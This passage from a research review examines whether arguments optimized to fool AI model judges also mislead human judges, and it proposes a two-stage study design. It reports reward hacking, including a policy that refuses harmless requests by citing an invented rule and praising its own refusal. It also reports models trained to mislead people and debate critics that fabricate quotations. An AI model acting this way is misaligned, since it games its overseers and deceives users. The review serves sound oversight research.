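where the strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. A judge who starts at 20% and hears evidence of strength 8 should move from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If β is 0.5, the judge underreacts to the evidence and reaches only 41%. If α is 0.5, the judge gives too little weight to the starting belief and reaches 80%.

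Cheng and colleagues tested the method on trials from the Old Bailey, the London court whose records were also used in the prosecutor experiment described earlier. Large models could approximate the equations from instructions alone, but small ones often could not. Training small models to follow the equations reduced their error by 26.5% on settings of the equations that were not used in training. This error was measured against the equations, and the researchers chose values such as α and β themselves, so a model could follow an equation perfectly and still differ from real jurors.

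In the tests of the instructions, the evidence arrived in a fixed order and no debater tried to persuade the judge. But Cheng and colleagues also trained small persuader models against the simulated judges, so those judges did face optimized arguments. Persuaders trained against several types of judge shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against judges following Bayes' rule, and the advantage remained when they argued before GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini result shows only that what the persuaders learned also worked on another model. A test on people would have to compare how far the same arguments move human judges and the models that simulate them.

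## Whether attacks and fixes found on models carry over to people

An attack transfers when an argument selected against one judge also misleads another. Suppose 30% of the arguments that fool a model also fool people. The model has helped to find them only if fewer than 30% of the arguments that fail on the model would fool people. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference,

P(fools people | fools the model) − P(fools people | fails on the model),

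and experiments have mostly measured only the first term.

### From one model judge to another

Text optimized against one model can fool a second model that had no part in the optimization. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this with everyday requests, many of which have no answer key. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to predict the score from 0 to 9 that this reference model would give an answer, then trained three small policies against those judges. Finally, the reference model scored the policies' answers.

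Most policies trained against judges that gave their scores immediately ended up with the top score from their own judge, while their scores from the reference model rose at first and then fell. The policies had found weaknesses in their judges that the reference model did not share. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Other judges learned to reason before scoring by imitating the reference model's written reasoning. The reference model also gave high scores to policies trained against these judges, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B was refusing harmless requests. In the 100 answers they inspected, it consistently cited a rule it had made up and added a favourable review of its own refusal. The reference model still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern.

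The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. It is a judge in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares each answer with one from a baseline model. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing about 90% of the time, which ranked this small model above several much larger ones. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a policy trained on comparisons between answers reached 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts. Policies built on the other two starting models did not do as well, so transfer depended on the attacker as well as the judges.

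A judge's agreement with the reference model did not determine whether exploits carried over. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference model | Reference model's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores at once | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Low |
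| 4 billion, reasons in its own way | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, imitates the reference model's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, imitates the reference model's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The two judges with 4 billion parameters agreed with the reference model almost equally well, but only the one that had imitated the reference model's reasoning led policies to a trick that also fooled the reference model. Judges that reach their verdicts in the same way may share more weaknesses than judges that only reach the same verdicts. Policies may also stop exploring once they find something that works, as in the exposure experiments described earlier. If so, a policy that finds a judge's own crude flaws would not go on to find the subtler ones that the judge shares with others.

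Liu, Yu and colleagues report no test of this trick on people, and it seems unlikely to work on them. Someone who asks for an essay on good habits and gets a refusal can see that there is no essay. A model judge receives the request, the answer and its own instructions as one stream of text, so part of the answer can pass for something the user or the developer wrote. GPT-4.1, for example, tended to treat requirements that a policy had added as if they came from the user. The single player that Kenton and colleagues trained wrote comments in the judge's voice, which probably exploited the same confusion. Models can share a weakness because they are all language models, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to people.

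### Detective debates judged by people

Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University came closest to testing this directly. They used four detective stories with known culprits. Two language models debated each story in six speeches, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal so that the speaker kept returning to a fact from the opening (anchoring), relied on a logical fallacy, described ordinary facts in legal or technical jargon, or argued at greater length (verbosity). With two versions of each style for each side of each story, there were 64 manipulated debates and four unaltered ones.

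Six models judged every debate before any participant did. A manipulated debate passed if, compared with the models' verdicts on the unaltered debate, at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. If a debate failed, the researchers generated a new version. In effect, this was a small search with the six models as search judges and people as held-out judges.

The researchers recruited 400 people from 35 countries through Prolific, a website for research participants, and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Each participant read one debate without seeing the story and chose a side. Readers chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker used one. By the measure defined earlier, this is a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the manipulation, with a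 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

The estimated shifts for the four styles were similar, at 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant on its own. About 75 people read each style, so the standard error was 5 to 6 points and only a shift of about 11 points or more would have reached significance.

The unaltered debates don't fit the pooled result very well. Of their 72 readers, 70.8% chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a manipulation. Compared with these readers, the manipulations helped the second speaker by 21 points and did not help the first speaker. The formula for the shift assumes that both sides benefit equally. With only 72 readers, the imbalance may be chance, but the pooled shift of 8.6 points could also be the average of a large effect for the second speaker and no effect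 for the first.

### How far the same debates moved the models

Gefei Liu and colleagues published every model's verdict, which makes it possible to calculate the same shift for models. In the quarterback story, the six models read eight debates in which the first speaker used a manipulation and eight in which the second speaker did. They chose the first speaker in 35 of 48 verdicts in the one case and in 14 of 48 in the other, so the shift is

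½ (35/48 − 14/48) = 21.9 percentage points.

The necklace story gives 24.0 points, the briefcase story 25.0 and the trophy story 30.2, and all four together give 25.3. The models seem to have been about three times as easy to sway as people.

But screening could have produced most of this shift. Every debate that passed had moved at least one model in six towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the shift had to be at least 1/6, or 16.7 points, whatever effect the manipulations had.

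Random variation can raise it further. Suppose three models favour each side of the unaltered debate, and each model has a 10% chance of reversing its verdict on a new version for no particular reason. A version passes if none of the three models on the manipulated side leaves it and at least one of the other three joins, which has a probability of

0.9³ × (1 − 0.9³) = 0.20.

One useless rewrite in five would pass, and those that passed would show an average shift of about 18 points.

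In the quarterback story, GPT-5.4 sided with the manipulated side in all 16 debates. This is weak evidence that the manipulations worked on it, because the debates were screened using its verdicts, and a model that decided by tossing a coin could have produced the same record. GPT-5.4 had chosen the first speaker in the unaltered debate. When the first speaker used the manipulation, a switch by GPT-5.4 would have made the debate fail the screening. When the second speaker used it, GPT-5.4 was the only model that switched in six of the eight debates, so those six would have failed without its switch. Human verdicts played no part in the screening, so this kind of selection cannot have inflated the 8.6 points.

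Some models moved much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the manipulated side in 24 of the 64 debates, a shift of 38 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only four, a shift of 6 points. People came closest to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without human results to compare, an experimenter choosing one of the six models to stand in for people could easily have picked one that moved four times as far as people did.

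People and models also differed in which stories were hard for them. The table shows how often each group identified the culprit, counting only the 242 participants whose explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | 72% | 51% |
| Necklace | 66% | 34% |
| Trophy | 51% | 71% |
| Briefcase | 29% | 56% |

People did best on the two stories where the models did worst. In the necklace story, marks from a guest's high heels pointed to the culprit. Of the 34 participants who relied on physical evidence, 29 chose correctly, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of the others reasoned that an innocent colonel could have hidden the necklace in his large pockets.

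Over all the debates, people chose the first speaker 61% of the time, while the models did so 40% of the time. These preferences may reflect the stories rather than the speaking order, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the groups, since both read the same debates. Gefei Liu and colleagues had planned to test whether people and models judge differently. They dropped the comparison, partly because the debates they had screened with models moved people in the same direction as the models.

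### The missing comparison

The study does not show that the models could pick out what works on people, because people never saw the manipulated debates that failed the screening. The published result would be the same whether those debates would also have moved people by 8.6 points, in which case the screening added nothing, or by only one point, in which case it was very useful.

The study also lacks a comparison group of rewrites without any manipulation. The researchers could have had a model rewrite one side's speeches in plain style until a version passed the screening. Some of the effect on people may come from keeping the more convincing of several drafts, as in best-of-n selection, and have little to do with anchoring or jargon.

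Comparing the manipulated debates could partly make up for this, since a debate that moved four models should move people more than a debate that moved one. But only about five people read each manipulated debate, so the share who chose a given side has a standard error of around 22 percentage points, which would hide any such pattern in a single debate.

The overall interval may be too narrow because the analysis treats all 369 verdicts as independent, even though some people read the same debate. If the remaining correlation between two readers of the same debate is 0.1, the interval widens to about 2.0 to 15.2 points, and at 0.3 its lower end is close to zero. These wider intervals account only for variation between debates, and four stories are too few to give a good estimate of how much the effect varies from story to story.

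In the verbosity condition, the longer speeches contained a second reason with supporting facts, so a reader who found them more convincing was not necessarily making a mistake. The result holds without this condition, since the other three styles average 7.8 points, with a rough interval of 1.5 to 14.2.

The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a speech's style can sway people even when an opponent argues the other side, but much weaker evidence that a model can predict which speeches will.

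### Training against an imitation of human judgment

An earlier experiment, which used single answers instead of debates, trained policies against stand-ins for people and then measured the effect on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model to answer questions about the long stories in QuALITY and to argue for its answers. One version used a reward model trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and another used a reward model trained on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots.

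A third policy wrote programs. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation among human verdicts themselves (0.63).

Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the story. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. Training had hardly made the outputs more correct, but people accepted more of the incorrect ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the second. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

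Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The reward models never received the story, and the policy received only a short excerpt. When they had GPT-4o compare the excerpts with the full stories, it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking the information needed to answer. A policy without that information has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

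Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training set-ups with the full story and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the story but kept the rest of the new set-up, the hacking was still absent, but accuracy stayed near chance. So the missing text explains the failure to learn, but the original hacking may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the tests on people.

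*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They write that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check long texts either. This is a reasonable defence of using a weak judge, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy.

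The critique casts considerable doubt on the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it weakens the evidence on transfer less. Whatever made the policies argue as they did, their rewards in this stage of training came only from stand-ins, and their arguments misled people who could consult the story or run the program. However, these stand-ins imitated human judgment, and most model judges have not been built to do that. The trick that fooled gpt-oss-120b also transferred from judges that had imitated its reasoning. Since both attacks transferred from an imitation to the original, attacks on a judge that has not learned specifically from human verdicts may transfer less to people.

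### Altered pictures

Vision researchers have studied a similar question for longer. Very slight changes to many pixels can make an image classifier mistake one thing for another, and at first these changes didn't seem to affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that fooled several classifiers at once, and showed people the altered images for less than a tenth of a second. The changes influenced which category people chose.

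People who see a picture only briefly are partly guessing, which might have made them unusually easy to sway. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed participants two altered versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. More often than chance would predict, people chose the version altered to make a classifier label it a cat.

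These results show that an attack can carry over to people even when they would never have noticed it. But choosing between two nearly identical pictures is a sensitive test, and a slight preference is a much smaller effect than mistaking an elephant for a cat. In a similar test for debates, people would choose the more convincing of two nearly identical speeches. This could detect much smaller effects than asking them for a verdict on who is guilty, but many of those effects would never change a verdict.

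### Fixes that people can adopt

Debates with human judges can directly adopt fixes that change the rules, such as word limits, verified quotations, extra speeches and instructions to the judge. Retraining a model on examples of tricks changes the model's weights, which doesn't help a human judge. Teaching people to recognize the same tricks is a different intervention and needs its own test.

Even a rule that people can adopt may not help them. Some rules help mainly by changing what the debaters write, and a rule that leads them to produce clearer evidence should help any judge who responds to evidence. Other rules compensate for a particular flaw in the judge. The word limits that Kenton and colleagues used to restrain critics worked partly because their judge overrated long critiques, so they will be most useful for people who also overrate them.

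Kenton and colleagues also tested whether an extra speech could make up for a weaker judge. They turned off their judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems by itself. They compared giving the judge a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal. During training, the judge's verdicts remained most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable with the solution alone. The accuracy of the solutions followed the same order.

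With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique. The weakened judge's correlation with the truth started lower but declined at about the same rate. Adding a rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary experiments with the normal judge, which already held up well.

The debates were less encouraging. Without a rebuttal, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. When the proposer could reply, it also made accusations and wrote in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues consider this tentative good news.

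In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead it. As with the normal judge, training overrode this instruction for the proposer, and its accuracy recovered. But the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable.

A model that has to answer without thinking is somewhat like a rater in a hurry, so a rebuttal might help people too. But an extra speech takes people time and attention. The benefit may also come from the critic no longer speaking last, which would help most with a judge that overrates the last speaker. If people favour the first speaker, as they may have done in the detective debates, a rebuttal could give the proposer too much of an advantage.

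### Fixes that failed

Kenton and colleagues also report several remedies that did not work. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than showing it one, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy fell quickly after the peak. Debates that allowed a draw, or used a critic that did not train along with the proposer, did no better than having no critic.

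Some of these failures are more likely than others to carry over to people. The researchers suspect that writing numbered steps took up capacity the proposer needed for the mathematics. If so, the steps would cause the same problem whoever judged the result. A critic that never adapts would also fall behind an improving proposer under any judge. But the failure of comparisons may be specific to the judge. A person who finds it hard to grade a proof could still find it easy to say which of two proofs has a gap, so comparisons are worth testing on people even though they failed with a model.

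Written criteria are another example. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave a judge criteria for each request, it agreed more with the reference model, but policies still learned to exploit it. Gefei Liu and colleagues suggest checklists for human debate judges because research on courtroom judges supports them. The judge in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment gave its score without reasoning, so it never worked through the criteria as a person with a checklist would. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a checklist would help people.

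The detective debates offer some indirect evidence on whether warning people about manipulation would help. Participants reported noticing bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the unaltered ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the other participants did (48% versus 63%). However, they named it after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased. Participants who said they were familiar with the kind of bias in their debate followed it as often as everyone else.

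Telling people to focus on physical evidence might help them find the culprit, but it may not protect them from manipulation. Participants who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, although much of this difference comes from the necklace story. In the manipulated debates, those who cited physical evidence still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time. Tests of a fix for people should therefore measure both whether it makes them more accurate and whether it makes them harder to manipulate.

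### Why a robust model is weak evidence of a robust person

An attacker might have 1,000 misleading arguments, of which 200 fool a model and 150 fool a person, including 50 that fool both. If a developer retrains the model until only ten of the 200 still fool it, the model is much more robust, but all 150 still fool the person.

Retraining the model also changes what a search against it can reveal about the person. Before retraining, the search could find 50 of the person's 150 weaknesses. If retraining removed shared weaknesses and those only the model has at the same rate, only two or three of the remaining ten arguments would fool the person, and a failed search would be falsely reassuring. If it removed the model's own weaknesses first, all ten would fool the person, and each success against the model would be a lead to one of the person's weaknesses.

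Pictures appear to resemble the second case. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that small changes designed to fool ordinary classifiers had little effect on what people saw. Equally small changes designed using robust classifiers, which had been trained to resist such attacks, often altered what people reported seeing. Robustness therefore made a classifier a better tool for finding people's weaknesses, rather than a sign that people were robust too. Arguments may not behave like pictures, but an experimenter who wants to find attacks that work on people has a reason to optimize them against robust judges as well as weak ones.

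A judge may also seem robust only because the evaluator has the same weakness. From the reference model's scores alone, Liu, Yu and colleagues would have concluded that reasoning judges had prevented reward hacking. Reading the answers showed them that this was wrong. Checking against known correct answers also helps guard against this mistake.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and policy have similar architectures and training data, whereas the gap between people and far more capable systems could lead to different failures. They add that the comparison would be apt if developers used an older model to judge a newer one, as may happen in practice. Results about model judges would then apply fairly directly. If people supply the verdicts, training will reward debaters for whatever misleads people, including arguments that no search against a model would have selected.

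## Testing transfer with a two-stage study

To find out whether models can pick out the arguments that mislead people, an experimenter has to show people both the arguments that fooled the models and the ones that didn't. In the first stage, an attacker searches for arguments that fool model judges. In the second, the experimenter freezes the results and shows them to people.

### Searching on models, then freezing

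One of the vision experiments mentioned earlier used this design. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures of animals and vegetables to fool ten image classifiers. Before showing the pictures to 38 people, they tested them on two other classifiers, where the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. These two classifiers had the same architectures as some of the original ten, so fooling them is weak evidence that the attack would work on a very different judge. In a debate study, the held-out judges should come from companies whose models were not used in the search.

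With debates, the experimenter has to freeze the whole transcript. The opponent should be able to answer each candidate argument during the search, and people should then read the debate with that answer unchanged. The experimenter should also publish the transcripts and the planned analysis before the first participant reads a debate. Otherwise the experimenter may be tempted to drop an argument that did badly with the first 50 readers, which would make the remaining arguments look more effective than they are.

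### Four groups of arguments

Ordinary arguments are the writer's first attempts, written without search or special instructions. They show how far each debate leans towards one side before anyone attacks it.

The selected arguments are the ones that fooled the search judges. Testing only these arguments on people can show that people are open to manipulation, but not that the models helped to find it.

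Failed arguments come from the same search and the same instructions as the selected arguments but did not persuade the search judges. If they sway people as much as the selected arguments do, then selecting by the models' verdicts did not help find arguments that persuade people. The failed arguments must still be competent, because any judge can tell a good speech from a garbled one. Liu and colleagues had a model score both sides of every debate on six qualities, such as clarity and use of evidence, and kept a debate only if each side scored at least 27 out of 30. Applying the same threshold to all four groups would keep out garbled speeches.

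Matched arguments contain the same facts as the selected ones and about as many words, but were not selected for persuasiveness. Comparing the two shows whether the selected arguments win simply because they are longer or better supported. Liu and colleagues' software is useful here because it separates the content plan, which fixes the facts and conclusions of each speech, from the style plan, which governs the wording.

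Elsayed and colleagues made their matched pictures by turning each alteration upside down before adding it. This kept the amount of distortion the same, but the alteration no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped alterations changed the held-out classifiers' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. With pictures of pets, 22 of 35 people made more mistakes when the alteration was unflipped than when it was flipped.

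The researchers also included pictures for which both available answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered to look like a dog in a session about cats and dogs. People chose the targeted animal more than half the time, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain. A debate study can make a similar check by applying the manipulation to side A for some readers and to side B for others. If the manipulation only confuses readers, the share who choose side A will be the same in both groups.

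### The main estimate

For each argument i, let mᵢ be the number of percentage points by which it moves held-out models towards its side, compared with the ordinary version of the debate. Let hᵢ be the same quantity for people. The main estimate is the slope b in

hᵢ = a + b mᵢ.

If b is 0.3, an argument that moves the models 10 points further than another will move people about 3 points further. The constant a is the effect on people of an argument that doesn't move the models. If a is large and b is zero, the arguments sway people, but their effect on the models doesn't predict which ones sway people most. The experimenter should also calculate b using only the arguments for the wrong side, since moving people towards the truth is not a failure of judgment.

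Random error in hᵢ only makes b less certain, so a few readers per argument are enough if there are many arguments. Random error in mᵢ is more harmful because it pulls b towards zero. Eight model verdicts on each version of a debate leave an error of about 25 points in mᵢ, while 800 leave 2.5 points. If the arguments' true effects on the models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated slope would be about a seventh of its true size with eight verdicts and 94% of it with 800. Model verdicts are cheap enough to collect 800 per version.

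### How many readers

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison between two groups whose verdicts are split roughly evenly needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

readers per group, where d is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that could go either way.

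The manipulations in the detective debates moved people by 8.6 points. A study needs about 530 readers per group to detect a difference of that size between manipulated and ordinary debates. But if side A uses the manipulation in one group and side B uses it in the other, the two groups move in opposite directions and end up 17.2 points apart. Doubling the difference cuts the required group size to a quarter, about 133 readers per group or 266 in total.

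This establishes only that the manipulation works. Comparing selected with failed arguments takes many more readers, because both may have some effect. Suppose the selected arguments move held-out models 20 points more than the failed ones do, and people move a third as far as models. The difference among people is then 6.7 points, and each kind of argument needs about 880 readers, even if half of them see the manipulation on side A and half on side B. If using only the most and least successful arguments from the search widens the gap on held-out models to 40 points, 220 readers for each kind are enough.

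Smaller studies can easily miss a real difference. Carro and colleagues had one group of people answer a question about the claim they had seen debated, and another group answer one about a related claim. The groups were right 57.6% and 58.4% of the time, and the researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims. But with about 90 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points. Two groups of that size could score the same even if one kind of argument were 8.6 points more effective than the other.

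### How many debates and stories

Readers of the same debate tend to reach similar verdicts, so the second reader adds less information than the first. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. With m readers per debate, the required number of readers grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

A worked example in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* uses ρ = 0.05 and groups of 20, which gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The same design effect would raise the debate study's requirement from 266 readers to 519, spread over 26 debates. With five readers per debate, the design effect falls to 1.2, and 319 readers on 64 debates are enough. Nobody knows ρ for debates in advance, but according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20.

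Extra readers can't make up for too few debates. However large m gets, k debates are equivalent to at most k/ρ independent readers. With ρ = 0.05, eight debates are equivalent to at most 160, but the study needs 266.

Stories raise a different problem, because the same story can appear in every group. *Design effect in multicenter studies* gives separate formulas for clusters that belong to one group and clusters that contribute to both. If a story favours the gardener over the butler, it does so in every group, so comparing the groups cancels this out. The comparison doesn't cancel differences between stories in how well a manipulation works. Suppose the effect averages 8.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8 between stories. With four stories, power would be below 60% no matter how many readers took part. With 20 stories, about 400 readers would give 80% power, before any correction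 for shared debates.

Psychologists often make the same mistake with words and pictures. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most power formulas don't cover experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of materials. They recommend at least 1,600 responses per condition in reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people who each respond to 40 words. Debate researchers can't get that many responses from so few people if each person judges only one debate. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* adds that a replication should use new participants and new materials, which for debates means new stories.

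The four groups would need about 4,200 people in total, based on 880 readers per group multiplied by a design effect of 1.2. Paying them the $4.50 per person that Liu and colleagues paid would cost about $19,000 before bonuses, less than a tenth of what it would cost to run the earlier example search on people.

### Why the effect shrinks

Selection inflates an argument's search score, so an experimenter who uses search scores to decide how many readers to recruit will recruit too few. Scores from held-out models are a better starting point, with extra readers added because people may respond even less than those models do.

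The published 8.6 points may also be too high. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* describes this problem in research on perception, where selecting for statistical significance removes small estimates and leaves large ones. If the true shift in the detective debates were 5 points, a study as large as the published one would reach significance only about 40% of the time, and its significant estimates would average almost 8 points. To detect a 5-point shift, a new study would need about 390 readers on each side of the comparison instead of 133.

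Searching against several model families reduces the shrinkage. Suppose 2% of candidate arguments exploit a weakness that all judges share and, for each judge, 20% exploit quirks specific to that judge. If the search uses one judge, only about 9% of the successful arguments exploit the shared weakness. If an argument has to fool three judges with unrelated quirks, that figure rises to about 72%. Three models from one family would help less, because they probably share many quirks.

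The screening in the detective debates was much looser, because a debate could pass by moving only one of six models. In the published verdicts, 38 of the 64 manipulated debates moved exactly one model, and only four moved three or more. (In 16 of the debates, fewer than three models were on the other side to begin with.) Most of these debates could therefore have passed because of one model's quirk.

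Elsayed and colleagues suspect that using several classifiers was important for fooling people. When they altered a picture of a cat to look like a dog, the result looked less like a dog as they reduced the number of classifiers from ten to one. They used only one picture, chosen because it already resembled a dog, so this is more an illustration than a test.

### Models that could not argue for wrong answers

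If the arguments are weak, a study may find no effect on people even though better arguments would mislead them. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how researchers at New York University ran into this problem and abandoned their project. Their human judges, who couldn't program, saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. Two models debated the question, or a single model argued for one of the outputs. The judges could also use a search engine.

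The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges and four questions. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot. With a single adviser, they were right 10 of 10 times in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. The researchers don't regard this as evidence against debate. They wanted to study a large gap in expertise that the models could exploit, but the dishonest advisers rarely fooled the judges, so they weren't exploiting such a gap.

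The first pilot used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, and it argued vaguely. One adviser, for example, defended a wrong output by citing the program's "broader, metaphorical analysis". The second pilot used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On easy questions it often refused or switched to the correct answer, and on hard ones the honest side also made many mistakes. Giving the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps helped only slightly.

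The pilots had only seven dishonest advisers. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.6% with honest advisers, 87.5% with dishonest ones and 70% overall, which implies eight honest advisers and two dishonest ones. The same calculation gives five dishonest advisers in the first pilot. All seven failed, but that is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. The transcripts are better evidence that the models argued badly. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same program, which illustrates clustering.

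These models were from around 2024. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained on Old Bailey cases were far more prone to mislead, so finding a capable attacker should now be easier. An experimenter can test an attacker with little effort by having it argue for wrong answers without an opponent. If it rarely fools a held-out model or a small group of people even when unopposed, the main study is not worth running.

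### Questions that readers cannot look up

Online participants can search for an answer or ask a chatbot, so even obscure real facts are risky to use. Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Before the debate, people were right 41% to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But when the researchers assigned the commercial models no belief, the models were already right 85% to 93% of the time. An argument that fails on a model that already answers correctly could still fool a reader who doesn't know the answer.

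The New York researchers saw the same difficulty in replacing their judges with a model. A better model judge is more likely to be able to answer the question on its own, so it would have to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming.

Newly written mysteries avoid both problems, as long as the solutions stay private until the study ends. Published stories are less safe because a model may have read them during training. The wrong answer also has to be plausible. Liu and colleagues took their mysteries from a website where readers vote on the suspects, and used the innocent suspect with the most votes as the wrong answer. With new mysteries, a small group of test readers could vote instead. The experimenter should then ask other people and the model judges to solve each story without a debate, and discard any story that either group solves too often.

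The answer labels also have to be right. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong, and the project dropped several datasets because of the quality of their answers. One was APPS, which had supplied the programs for the second New York pilot. An attack search makes label errors a bigger problem because it tends to select the mislabeled questions. For example, an attacker who argues for the answers labeled wrong might win on 90% of the mislabeled questions, because those answers are true, and on 20% of the rest. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about 19% of the attacker's apparent successes would be cases where the judge was right to be persuaded.

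### Reading the results

The table lists the main patterns of results the study could produce. "Effect" means a shift towards the side using the argument, compared with the ordinary version of the debate.

| Effect on held-out models | Effect on people | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Selected arguments have more effect than failed ones | Selected arguments have more effect than failed and matched ones | Models can help find arguments that mislead people |
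| Selected arguments have more effect than failed ones | Selected and failed arguments have equal effects, larger than matched ones | The attacker's instructions work on people, but the models can't tell which arguments work best |
| Selected arguments have more effect than failed ones | Selected and matched arguments have equal effects | Length or factual content can explain the effect on people |
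| Selected arguments have more effect than failed ones | No group has an effect | The models have a weakness that people don't appear to share |
| Selected arguments have more effect than failed ones | Failed arguments have more effect than selected ones | A search against these models discards the arguments that work best on people |
| No group has an effect | No group has an effect | The search found only quirks of its own judges, or the attacker was too weak |

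The study's precision limits how firmly we can conclude "equal" or "no effect." With 880 independent readers for each kind of argument and a gap of 20 points on held-out models, the estimate of b has a margin of error of about 0.23. An estimate of zero would still be consistent with people moving almost a quarter as far as the models do. Halving the margin would take four times as many readers, or arguments that differ twice as much in their effect on the models.

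## When people and models judge together

The two-stage study treats people and models as separate judges. A developer who trains debaters would probably use both, and people could then protect against a misleading argument only if they see it.

### Four ways to divide the judging

The table lists four mixed pipelines, in which people and models both influence the verdict or the training reward.

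| Arrangement | Who reads a debate | Whom the attacker must mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on human verdicts gives the reward | Only the model, though people judged the earlier debates it learned from | The model |
| A model judges and people audit a sample | The model reads every debate, people perhaps one in 100 | The model, and also a person if someone audits the debate |
| A model advises a person who decides | Both | The person, directly or through the adviser |
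| A panel of models sends disagreements to a person | Every model, and the person only when the models disagree | Either all the models, or some of the models and the person |

When a model trained on human verdicts is the only judge, the attacker can exploit any of its weaknesses, including those people don't share, because nobody reads the debate and could notice. The developer can retrain the model on human verdicts from recent debates, but each new version is the only judge until the next retraining.

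With an adviser, the person makes the final decision, but a person who always follows the advice adds no protection against an argument that misleads the adviser. The panel has a different weakness, because the person never sees an argument that misleads every model.

### Misleading both judges

Suppose people audit every debate, so that a wrong answer survives only if the model and the person both accept it. On ordinary debates the model errs 20% of the time (m = 0.2) and the person 10% (h = 0.1). If ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

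P(both err) = mh + ρ √[m(1 − m) h(1 − h)].

If the errors are independent, this gives 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 8%, which is almost as high as the person's error rate alone. The COVID-19 debates described earlier imply a correlation of about 0.24 between GPT-4o's errors and people's, which would make the joint error rate close to 5%.

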